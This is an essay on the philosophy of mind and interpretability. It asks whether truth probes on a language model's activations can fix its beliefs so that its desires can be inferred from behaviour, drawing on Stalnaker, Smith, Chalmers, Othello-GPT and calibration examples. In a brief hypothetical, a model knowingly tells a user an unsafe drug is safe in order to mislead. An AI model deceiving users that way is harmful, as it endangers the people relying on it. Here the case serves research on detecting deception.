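# Using beliefs probed from a language model's internals to attribute desires to it

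## Why desires cannot be read from behaviour without beliefs

People explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of someone who thinks that Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard she will be at tonight's party, and who therefore predicts that Jay will stay away. On a widely held philosophical view, a desire is a disposition to act, and which desire it is depends on what the agent believes. It is disputed whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have desires in this sense. But researchers can record every number a model computes while it processes a text, which they cannot do with a person. They also train probes, small separate models that predict from those numbers whether a statement is true, and they often describe a probe's output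 as the model's belief about the statement. If that description is right, researchers could use probes to identify the model's beliefs and its behaviour to identify its dispositions, and the two together would show what the model wants. The main obstacle is that philosophers usually explain belief in terms of desire as well.

The prediction about Jay goes from a belief and a desire to an act. Inferring a belief and a desire from an act is much harder. Suppose Ben leaves the house on a grey morning with an umbrella. He may want to stay dry and expect rain. He may also want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. The second belief is strange, but paired with the desire to get wet, it explains the act exactly as well as the ordinary pair does. We can produce more such pairs by choosing any outcome, such as the mayor resigning, and crediting Ben with a desire for it and a belief that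 carrying an umbrella will bring it about.

Watching Ben for longer helps less than one might hope, because his behaviour could still fit a desire to get wet. He might leave the umbrella at home on sunny days because he thinks umbrellas only work when there are clouds, and open it when the rain starts because he thinks an open umbrella draws more water. We dismiss these explanations because people who have handled umbrellas learn that they keep the rain off. But we are then assuming that Ben believes this too, based on general knowledge of people rather than anything he did with the umbrella.

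Beliefs are just as hard to read from behaviour alone, because a mental state leads to a particular behaviour only in combination with other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes Gene, who believes it is going to rain but enjoys singing in the rain, and so takes neither raincoat nor umbrella. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both raised this kind of objection in 1957 to logical behaviourism, the doctrine that statements about the mind mean the same as statements about behavioural dispositions.

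### Desire as a disposition to act

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls the action-based theory the most widely held account of desire. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, call it the main dogma of the subject, a view that philosophers presuppose in many debates but rarely defend in detail. In its simplest form, the theory is that an organism desires a state of affairs p if and only if it is disposed to act to bring p about. The definition requires only a disposition because people often want things they are not trying to get. Someone may crave a mango when there are none in the house but be unwilling to go out and buy one.

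The standard objection concerns tics. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act in a way that results in stuttering, so the simple theory implies that she wants to stutter. The theory goes wrong because it considers only what behaviour in fact brings about, and this causes problems for deliberate action too. In *Reason and Desire*, Smith (1988) discusses a man who wants a gin and tonic and drinks from the glass in front of him, which contains gin mixed with petrol. Smith is concerned there with what makes a desire irrational, but the case also counts against the simple theory, because the man is disposed to do something that will result in his drinking petrol, which he does not want to do.

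The usual repair brings in belief, so that to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring p about. This version handles both cases correctly, because the woman's stuttering is not explained by an expectation that it will get her something, and the man believes that the glass holds gin and tonic. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Michael Smith gave the clearest statement of this theory, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and the later book *The Moral Problem*. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, sums up Smith's position by saying that a desire is a bunch of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. We can call this the belief-relative account of desire. It contains a belief slot, which the agent's beliefs must fill before anyone can read a desire from the agent's behaviour.

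Even an observer who knew all of someone's beliefs would have to work out their desires as a set, from many choices, because how far a person acts on one desire depends on their other desires. Smith points out in a footnote that he wants money and believes he could get it by killing his wife and collecting the insurance, yet he is not irrational for having no desire to kill her. His other desires rule that out.

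Some critics think the account is wrong about desire altogether. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and who is so nervous about this that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will cause a double fault, but he does not want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau answer that a desire is a state whose function is to produce the action, and causing double faults is not the function of a belief about them. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he sees no good in it and takes no pleasure in it. This example has persuaded others that motivation without any positive evaluation is not desire. People also seem to want some things that no action could secure, such as never having been born.

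These objections have led to rival theories that tie desire to pleasure, to apparent goodness, to attention or to reward-based learning. On those theories, the puzzle about Ben's umbrella changes or disappears. If desiring p were just believing that p is good, as one of them holds, a complete description of someone's beliefs would already include their desires. The belief-relative account is still the natural starting point, because many philosophers accept it and because observers of a language model have to rely mostly on its behaviour.

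### Stalnaker's two definitions

The account of belief that usually goes with this account of desire has the same shape. Stalnaker (1984), in the book *Inquiry*, gives the two side by side, in a passage that Stanley, in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, quotes in full. Stalnaker calls belief and desire "correlative dispositional states of a potentially rational agent" and defines them roughly as follows:

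- An agent desires that p if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about in a world where its beliefs, whatever they are, were true.
- An agent believes that p if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires, whatever they are, in a world where p and its other beliefs were true.

Stalnaker's version differs slightly from the encyclopedia's, which requires the agent to have beliefs about what its actions are likely to achieve. Stalnaker requires only that the actions would work in a world that matched the agent's beliefs, so an agent can meet his condition without having an explicit opinion about the results of its actions.

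The phrase "whatever they are", which appears in both definitions, makes them circular. An observer needs to know the agent's beliefs to apply the definition of desire, but needs to know the agent's desires and its other beliefs to apply the definition of belief. If the observer assumes Ben believes that umbrellas keep rain off, the first definition implies that he wants to stay dry, and given that desire, the second confirms the belief. If the observer instead assumes Ben believes that umbrellas attract rain, the definitions fit a desire to get wet equally well.

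The two definitions are not independent enough to determine both beliefs and desires. They come close to stating the same condition, that the agent's dispositions would tend to satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. Similarly, the equations x = 10 − y and y = 10 − x both hold for 3 and 7, for 5 and 5, and for endlessly many other pairs. A third fact about x or y, from some other source, would settle both values. Stalnaker adds a further condition, which ties the content of a belief to what causes it.

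Smith tried instead to distinguish beliefs from desires by what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith turned this metaphor into a test. When an agent has a perception with the content that p is false, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to persist and dispose the agent to make p true. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that the test fails however one describes the perception. If it is a mere appearance, some beliefs survive it. For example, an experienced driver who sees apparent puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. If the agent has to accept the appearance as accurate, the test relies on a belief to define belief. Some desires also fail to persist, like those of a sports fan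 who drops a team as soon as it starts losing.

Sobel and Copp have a good case against the test as an analysis of what belief is. But the circularity they find in its account of belief involves other beliefs, not desires. Someone who only wanted to know what an agent believes before asking what it wants could accept that circularity.

### Three readings of the holism objection

Philosophers who call belief and desire holistic mean that an agent cannot have either, and we cannot identify either, without the other. According to the holism objection, this is a problem for any plan to determine an agent's beliefs first and its desires afterwards. The objection has three possible meanings, and some are much more serious for such a plan than others.

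On the definitional reading, the complaint is just that the definition of each state mentions the other. This is the least worrying version, because there is a standard technique for removing such circles, which David Lewis developed from an idea of Frank Ramsey's. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, explains it using pain, but it works in the same way for Ben. Write down a small theory of how the states behave: the belief that it is raining tends to arise when rain falls in view, the desire to be dry tends to arise when the skin is cold and wet, and the two together tend to cause umbrella-carrying. Now replace the mental terms with variables. The theory becomes a claim R(x, y) about two internal states: x tends to arise when rain falls in view, y tends to arise when the skin is cold and wet, and x and y together tend to cause umbrella-carrying. Then:

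Ben believes that it is raining if and only if ∃x∃y (R(x, y) and Ben is in x).

In words, two states play these roles, and Ben is in the one that plays the first. The terms "belief" and "desire" do not appear on the right-hand side. The method defines both states "all at once", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism puts it.

Interdefinition is harmless only if the roles pick out a unique set of states in each individual. In the toy theory, the clauses about rain in view and wet skin ensure this. Without them, all that remains is that x and y together cause umbrella-carrying, which is still true if x and y swap places. A theory avoids this problem when it ties belief to something besides behaviour, which Stalnaker's two definitions alone do not do. Unfamiliar systems raise another worry. If the theory that defines belief describes the whole of human psychology,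 then a creature that reasons differently or feels no pain may not strictly have beliefs. Lewis and Sydney Shoemaker reply that it is enough to realise the theory approximately, but nobody has found it easy to say how close the approximation must be.

On the evidential reading, an observer's evidence for an agent's desires depends on assumptions about its beliefs, and vice versa. This is plainly true of much actual practice. Economists who infer preferences from choices assume something about what the choosers thought their options were. Behaviourist psychologists claimed to explain animal learning without mentioning mental states, but they typically kept their rats at a fraction of normal body weight, so that anyone could assume the rats were hungry and wanted the food. With that desire held fixed, observers could learn something about what the rats had come to expect.

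This dependence prevents us from identifying desires only if behaviour is our sole evidence. In the rat experiments, the experimenters knew about the rats' hunger from their weight and feeding schedule, independently of the behaviour they were trying to explain. A probe would instead provide independent evidence of beliefs. If a reliable reading of Ben's brain showed that he expects umbrellas to keep rain off, we could rule out the hypothesis that he carries one in order to get wet.

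The constitutive reading, on which a state is a belief only because of how it relates to desires, would do real harm. Stalnaker accepts something like this. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but no one thinks that the tree believes anything. Stalnaker writes that what makes some information-carrying states beliefs is "their connection, through desire, with action". Schlosser makes a similar claim. People who do not want to say what they believe are a problem for any definition of belief as a disposition to assert things, but Schlosser thinks they also show that the connection between belief and desire is essential to both. Interpretivism is another version of the constitutive reading. On this family of views, associated with Donald Davidson, Lewis and Daniel Dennett, a system has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it.

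Using beliefs to find desires runs into trouble only if belief depends on desire. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, names Smith as the leading defender of a thesis with the opposite dependence, on which a desire for a means is partly made up of the belief that it is a means, together with the desire for the end. An observer who starts with beliefs can accept this thesis, since it makes beliefs more useful for finding desires. But if a state's being a belief depends on desire, a probe that tracks the truth perfectly may have found only a state that carries information, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and not a belief.

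How serious this problem is depends on what the observer must know about the system's desires to identify its beliefs. A belief may only need to be the sort of state that would combine with whatever desires the system has, in which case the observer can recognise it without knowing those desires. But a belief may instead have to make sense of what the system does given the desires it actually has. The observer would then need to know the desires first, and so could not identify the beliefs needed to infer those desires from behaviour.

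### What a language model computes and what it does

We know roughly what counts as behaviour and what counts as an inner state in a person, but both need explaining for a language model. Goldstein and Levinstein briefly explain how language models work in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026).

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. At every layer, the model updates each token's vector using information from the tokens before it. The vector for "sat" in "The cat sat on the" at first carries information only about that word, but after some layers it may also reflect that a cat did the sitting. The vector the model computes for a token at a given layer is called an activation, and probes take activations as input.

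The model uses its last layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next, such as "mat" or "banana". The surrounding program then picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot produces a reply by repeating this process many times. The choice of token usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers, and any one answer is weak evidence of what the model is disposed to do. The probabilities are closer to what the belief-relative account means by a disposition.

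Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next token across a huge amount of existing text and adjust its weights, the numbers that govern its computations, to make the predictions more accurate. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, for example by having people or other AI systems rate the model's responses and making highly rated kinds of response more likely. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that pre-training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent what is true. It rewards plausible continuations, and post-training rewards other things.

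After training, a model's weights stay the same across conversations, while its activations exist only while it processes a particular text. The difference resembles the one between what a person knows and what they are thinking about. The weights may hold what the model needs to answer a question about the boiling point of ethanol, but a probe has no activation about ethanol to read until some text brings the subject up. A probe therefore always reads the model's reaction to a particular text, and researchers have to check whether the model would react the same way to other texts.

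Ben's umbrella has a counterpart in language models. Suppose a model tells a user that a certain drug is safe to take with alcohol, and it is not. The model may want to help but have the facts wrong, or it may have the facts right and want to mislead. A third possibility resembles Stampe's tennis player. If the conversation so far reads like a story in which somebody gets bad medical advice, then bad advice is the likelier continuation, and we can explain it without supposing that the model wants to give it. The model's answer is the same in all three cases. An accurate reading of what the model believed about the drug would distinguish the honest mistake from the lie, but it would not be enough to rule out the story.

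The account also requires dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein locate representations in the underlying model and dispositions to act in the chatbot that developers build on top of it. They think there is strong evidence for the representations but are more cautious about the dispositions. For them, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuing a goal is the best explanation of them, and they find the evidence from models playing games suggestive but not decisive. If the outputs were not stable in that way, the model would have no desires to find, even if we could read its beliefs perfectly.

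## The argument for fixing beliefs from the inside

Suppose again that a model tells a user a drug is safe to take with alcohol, and it is not. If we knew what the model believed about the drug, we could at least tell an honest mistake from a lie. The proposal is to get that knowledge from the model's activations, and only then ask what its behaviour shows about its desires. We can set it out as four premises:

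1. A model's activations carry information about the world.
2. A probe can read this information without relying on the model's choices.
3. What the probe reads is what the model believes.
4. Once we know what a model believes, its behaviour reveals what it desires.

If all four premises are true, researchers can identify a model's beliefs without assuming anything about its desires, and the circularity in Stalnaker's pair of definitions is not a problem. But some of the premises are much better supported than others.

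Premise 1 has the best evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Sceptics object that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a causal chain still connects them, since cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model. But carrying information about the board is a weak requirement, because the activations might hold only a record of the moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could work out the board from that.

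Premise 2 depends on how researchers train the probe. In the simplest case, they give it activations for statements that people already know to be true or false, along with the right answers. Nothing in this procedure depends on what the model says or chooses, so researchers don't have to assume anything about its desires. One objection is that the researchers supply the right answers, which makes it harder to interpret the probe's output as the model's own belief, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If researchers instead train the probe on the model's own answers, the objection is that those answers are behaviour.

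The constitutive reading of the holism objection challenges premise 3, because it implies that a probe may have found only information and not a belief. Interpretivists also reject premise 3, because they think behaviour determines what a system believes. Even supporters of internal measurement think belief requires more than information. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, including that the model uses it to produce its output.

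Premise 4 applies the belief-relative account. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help a truthful model to tell the truth and a deceptive model to deceive, so two models with the same beliefs could behave quite differently. According to Premise 4, if we know that two models have the same beliefs and they still behave differently, we can look for the explanation in what they want. This works only if the beliefs we attribute to the models are the ones behind their behaviour, so a difference between probed and enacted beliefs would undermine the premise. We also need to know the model's means-end expectations, which are its beliefs about what would happen if it gave one answer or another. A truth probe that reveals what a model thinks about the drug may reveal nothing about these expectations. Premise 4 also assumes that the model has stable dispositions to act.

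### Why not just offer the model a bet?

Decision theorists have long tried to recover people's beliefs and desires together from their preferences. Their representation theorems show that if someone's preferences are orderly enough, we can describe that person as maximising expected utility for some set of credences and utilities. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this will work for language models, because it is unclear whether models have preferences and because their behaviour is so limited.

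They also consider two simpler methods. To find out whether someone thinks P is more likely than Q, we can let them choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. To find out how likely they think P is, we can pay them for a forecast using the Brier score, a rule for grading probabilities. Someone who announces the probability x gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if P is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If their real credence is c, the payment they should expect is:

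1 − c(1 − c) − (x − c)²

Only the last term depends on what they announce, and the total is largest when x = c. So someone who wants as much money as possible does best by being honest.

That inference assumes that the person wants money. If a person with a credence of 0.3 wanted to lose money, they would do best to announce 1, and we would wrongly conclude that they were certain. We can usually assume that people want more money, just as the behaviourists could assume that an underfed rat wanted food. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot receive the payment and might not care about it if it could. Yamin and colleagues agree that it is hard to justify assuming any particular utility function for a model.

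Herrmann and Levinstein contrast this with the "perfect low-level access" that researchers have to a model's workings. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation, change one and see how the output changes, and restart the model from exactly the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to a brain scan that could show whether a person thinking about a claim believed it. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly say that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people but perfect internal access. They think this makes matters easier for theories that identify beliefs with internal representations than for interpretivism. But researchers who can read the weights and activations still have to work out what these values mean. Outsiders cannot read them at all when a model's weights are private.

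The claim that language models' behaviour is limited has also become dated. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein could write that the models do no long-term planning. By 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein were describing coding agents, which are models that write and run software. These agents break a job into parts, test the results and revise their plans when something fails.

Bets also work better than they used to. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked several models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains. In one domain, each case was a patient who might have chronic kidney disease, and the questions asked how likely the disease was, asked for a decision about testing, or offered a bet at stated odds. The researchers used a model's answers to some of the questions to infer a single number for each case, which they interpreted as the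 model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest ones.

These results show that a capable model can behave as if it had consistent beliefs, but not that behaviour alone can fix those beliefs. Smolin and Wilder stated the payoffs in the prompt for most of the decisions, including all the bets, so they already had a good idea of what the model was supposed to want. They also took the numerical scale of belief from the probabilities the model reported. In their equation, the log-odds that a model acts are a + b × (the log-odds of its belief), where a and b are constants estimated for each kind of decision. If we doubled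 the log-odds of every belief and halved b, the equation would fit the decisions exactly as well. But a model that had seemed to act once its credence reached 0.25 would now seem to act at 0.10, and we would think it cared far more about missing a case of the disease. So the best reason for looking inside a model is that even a great deal of observed behaviour would leave this trade-off between belief and desire open.

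### Stalnaker's indication condition

In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker had already proposed that something other than desire helps to fix what a belief is about. In a passage that Stanley quotes, Stalnaker calls belief a version of a relation he names indication. An agent believes p because it is in a certain state. Under optimal conditions, it would be in that state only if p were true, and because of p or something that entails p. Tree rings indicate a tree's age in the same way. Under good conditions, a tree has forty rings only if, and because, it is forty years old. In a severe drought, a tree may fail to grow a ring, so a tree of forty-one may have forty rings, which indicate the wrong age. A belief can be false in a similar way.

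This condition does not mention desire. People ordinarily come to think what Ben thinks about umbrellas because umbrellas keep the rain off. Umbrellas do not attract rain, so that cannot be why anyone comes to think it. Ben therefore believes that umbrellas keep the rain off, whatever he wants. The two definitions lacked this kind of independent fact. A truth probe depends on a similar connection, because it is designed to find activations that occur when a statement is true and not when it is false.

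The optimal conditions are hard to identify. Stanley cites Barry Loewer's requirement that we specify them without mentioning beliefs or meanings, because otherwise we would be assuming what we set out to explain. For a language model, we might pick the conditions in which its training text was accurate. But under those conditions, the things people often repeat are also true, so we still couldn't tell whether an activation indicates that a statement is true or only that people often repeat it.

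Mathematics causes a different problem for indication. Mathematical truths could not be false, so every state an agent can be in indicates that 7 + 5 = 12. Stanley observes that on Stalnaker's view of content there is only one mathematical truth, and we all know it. Whether a program can ever return a wrong result is often a mathematical fact too, so indication may not tell us much about what a coding agent believes about its code.

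Stalnaker would not accept the whole argument, because he thinks indication fixes only the content of a belief. On his view, a state must also be connected with action through desire to be a belief. His view supports the first two premises, but it supports premise 3 only if we add that the state the probe reads has this connection.

### Chalmers on logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the most ambitious plan for reading attitudes from the inside, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take a full description of an AI system's computations, with any relevant facts about its environment, and produce a running list of the system's propositional attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal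 of making that move, and then the move itself.

The plan comes from a thought experiment David Lewis published in 1974. Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Donald Davidson had set a similar problem but allowed only behaviour as evidence. Nobody could carry out Lewis's version on a real person, because we would need to know everything about their brain. Chalmers thinks it is closer to practical for AI systems, since we can know their computations almost completely, though he expects the work to take decades.

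Chalmers insists that a log must record the attitude as well as the proposition. If we found only that a system was representing a war, we would not know whether it believed that a war had happened or had war as a goal. He says that current probing methods apply to attitudes like belief but do not obviously extend to goals, unless we have independent information about what the goals are. To train a probe for whether there is a black piece on a certain Othello square, researchers can check the board, but they have no similar way to check a system's goals.

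Chalmers counts the belief-relative account among the classic principles for interpreting a system, and he thinks it reasonable to expect AI systems to obey some version of it. These remarks suggest another route to desires, in which we use probes to identify the beliefs and then use the principle to infer the goals from behaviour. But he adds that the principle is plausibly part of what it is to believe as well as to desire. If he is right, we cannot use a probe to show that a state is a belief without some evidence that the state is connected with action.

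Chalmers also suggests avoiding arguments about whether AI systems have minds by using looser notions than belief and desire. In a looser sense, even a thermostat can represent the room as being at 60 degrees and aim for 70. The argument from the inside works well for thermostats. We can read the sensor without knowing the setting, then infer that the thermostat aims for the reading at which the heating goes off. We need to read the thermostat's own sensor because, if it were faulty, using an accurate thermometer across the room would lead us to the wrong setting.

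### A coding agent and its test suite

A coding agent that has just written some code must decide whether to test it. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, discuss this kind of choice, in which an agent weighs the cost of writing and running a test against the cost of running buggy code. Suppose that running the whole test suite costs 1 unit of time and money. Let p be the agent's credence that the code has a bug and v the value it places on catching one, and assume for now that the suite would certainly catch it. An agent that maximises expected value runs the suite when:

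p × v ≥ 1

Suppose the agent runs the suite. It may think its code is shaky and care moderately about bugs, with a credence of 0.5 that there is a bug and a value of at least 2 on catching it. Or it may be nearly sure that its code is fine but regard a bug as a disaster, with a credence of 0.02 and a value of at least 50. Its behavior is the same in both cases, just as Ben carries the same umbrella whether he wants to be wet or dry.

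With a probe, we could tell which agent we have. If we probed the agent's credence for many pieces of code, we could also find the credence at which it switches from skipping the suite to running it. At that point p × v = 1, so v is 1 divided by the credence. An agent that switches at 0.05 values catching a bug at 20. Smolin and Wilder use the same arithmetic when they match a 5% threshold to a decision in which missing a real case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. In our example, an agent that runs the suite gains 20 − 1 = 19 if there is a bug and loses 1 if there isn't.

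To find a switching point, we need an agent whose choices vary with its credence. Ding and colleagues observe that agents often follow fixed routines, such as always reading the existing code first. If an agent runs the test suite every time, we learn at most that v is above some minimum, and the agent may be running it only out of habit.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to stated beliefs instead of probed ones. It analyzes an experiment with contracts that could make or lose money. It takes each model's own estimates of its chances of success as its beliefs, then infers from its decisions how much it values different amounts of profit. Every model's inferred preferences favored more profit over less, as a rational agent's should. This is a loose check, because many utility functions rise with profit, and an error in the stated chances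 could lead us to infer the wrong one.

An error in the probed belief causes an error in the inferred desire. Suppose the probe reads 0.05 at the switching point but the credence that guides the agent there is 0.25. The true value of v is then 4, but we would infer 20 and think the agent five times as worried about bugs as it is. In general, if the probe reads too low at the switching point by some factor, our estimate of v will be too high by the same factor. An error of a given size therefore matters more when the credence is low. If the probe reads 0.01 when the guiding credence is 0.05, we infer a value of 100 when the truth is 20. The same error of 0.04 near a credence of 0.5 would only move our estimate from 2 to about 2.2. So we are most likely to go badly wrong about how much a model cares about things it thinks improbable.

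The implied value also depends on the agent's other beliefs. If it thinks the suite would catch only half of all bugs, then a switch at 0.05 implies a value of 40 instead of 20. A probe for whether the code has a bug would not reveal how likely the agent thinks the suite is to catch it.

To attribute desires to an agent, we need a probe that reports the credences the agent acts on, even when they are inaccurate. Calibration instead fits the probe to the world, adjusting its output until, among pieces of code it rates at 0.05, one in twenty really has a bug. Ding and colleagues did something similar with a model's stated confidence in its answers to factual questions, and cut a standard measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. Calibration is useful for helping an agent act well, but it can make us misjudge the agent's desires. Suppose an agent has a credence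 of 0.25 in a bug where only one piece of code in twenty has one. A perfectly calibrated probe would read 0.05. We would then conclude that the agent cares intensely about bugs, when in fact it cares moderately and overestimates how common they are.

Yamin and colleagues have developed tests of whether a reported credence could be the one behind an agent's choices, without assuming anything about what the agent wants. If the credence captures all the information the agent acts on, then once we know the credence, we should learn nothing more about the truth from the agent's choice. The choices should also shift consistently in one direction as the credence rises. On medical diagnosis tasks, the researchers found that models' choices contained some information missing from their stated probabilities, though not much in the strongest models. The tests work for any measure of credence, so we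 could also apply them to a probe, and they might reveal that it misses something the agent is acting on.

But if the probe were consistently wrong, it would pass both tests and the error in our example would go undetected. If a guiding credence of 0.25 always produced a reading of 0.05, and higher credences always produced higher readings, then knowing the reading would be as good as knowing the credence. Yamin and colleagues prove that when a probe passes, some roughly rational agent could have the measured credences and still make the choices we observe. In our example, that agent values catching a bug at 20.

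## What a probe reads from a language model

If a probe outputs 0.05 when the credence guiding an agent is 0.25, it has detected something in the activations other than the agent's credence. To understand how this could happen, and what else a probe might detect instead of a belief, we need to know how researchers build probes.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual procedure. They start with statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." One of their sets has 1,594 statements, half of them true. They run a model, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each statement and record the activation for the last token, the full stop. Because the full stop comes last, its activation can reflect the whole statement. Each of this model's 32 layers has its own activation, a list of 4,096 numbers. At every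 layer, they fit a probe to 1,116 of the statements and test it on the other 478.

A large probe can memorise its training statements. When each activation contains more numbers than there are training statements, some set of weights will almost always classify every training statement correctly, even if someone labelled them by tossing a coin. Only success on new statements suggests that the probe has found something general. Poulis and colleagues score their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe rates every false statement above every true one.

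### Three ways to fit a probe

Most truth probes are linear, which means that they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. The weights form a vector w, which researchers call a direction because the total measures how far the activation lies along w. A logistic probe turns this total into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation minus the average activation in the training set. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, so that 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes about 0.95. Training adjusts w until the probabilities are high for true statements and low for false ones.

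Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, and we trained a probe on four statements:

| Statement | Activation | Logistic probe, w = (3, −3) | Difference of means, (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (3, 2) | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Paris is in Peru. | (1, 2) | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 7 + 5 = 12. | (−1, −2) | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 7 + 5 = 13. | (−3, −2) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

In this model, the first number is 2 higher for a true statement than for a false one on the same subject. Both numbers are 4 higher for statements about cities than for statements about arithmetic. The logistic probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the effect of the subject and leaves only the effect of truth.

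Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend a simpler direction, the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false) = (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0)

This direction does badly as a probe in our example. It rates "Paris is in Peru" above "7 + 5 = 12" because the subject still affects the first number. But it correctly describes how the model's activation differs between true and false statements. Adding (2, 0) to the activation for "Paris is in Peru" gives the activation for "Paris is in France", and adding a multiple of (3, −3) never does. So the direction that best separates true from false statements need not be the one along which the model represents truth. When the new data resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct for features like the subject, using a matrix that records how activations vary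 among statements with the same truth value. In the larger models they tested, even the uncorrected direction classified statements about as well as a logistic probe, and it was usually better for changing the model's answers.

Both methods need someone to supply the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, do without them, using a method called contrast-consistent search. They take a yes-no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version must be true and the other false, though the researchers don't tell the probe which. If the probe gives the two versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

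consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The total would be 0.25 for a probe that gave 0.5 to every answer, all from the confidence term, and 1 for a probe that gave 0 to every answer, all from the consistency term.

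A probe could also do well on both terms just by detecting whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions.

To try this on our four activations, let (3, 2) and (1, 2) now belong to "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Is Paris in France?", and (−3, −2) and (−1, −2) to "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Is 7 + 5 = 13?" The averages are already zero. The consistency term is zero only if the two answers to each question get opposite totals, so the two weights must be equal and opposite. The method therefore finds the same line as the logistic probe without using labels. But it doesn't determine which end of the line is true, since the weights (−3, 3) do as well as (3, −3). Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate.

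Across five models and ten datasets, their probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for any bias towards one answer, and a logistic probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried putting several wrongly answered questions before each new question. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a probe could stay accurate when a model's output got worse.

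### How Othello-GPT represents the board

Researchers who probe for truth usually assume that models represent the world, and the Othello experiment did the most to support this assumption. Its details also provide strong evidence that the activations hold more than a record of the moves.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

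In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of Othello, which they generated by choosing legal moves at random. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token. Training reduced the share of the model's top predictions that were illegal from 93.29%, with random weights, to 0.01%. The researchers also trained a copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its error was still only 0.02%, which shows that the model had not just memorised games.

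Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer of computation, which can detect more complicated patterns, got this down to 1.7%. But when the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the model with random weights, it was wrong about 26% of the time. The random copy's activations also preserve some information about the moves, so if the probe had been working out the board from the moves by itself, we would expect it to have done much better on that copy. The trained model therefore probably did most of the computation needed to get from the moves to the board.

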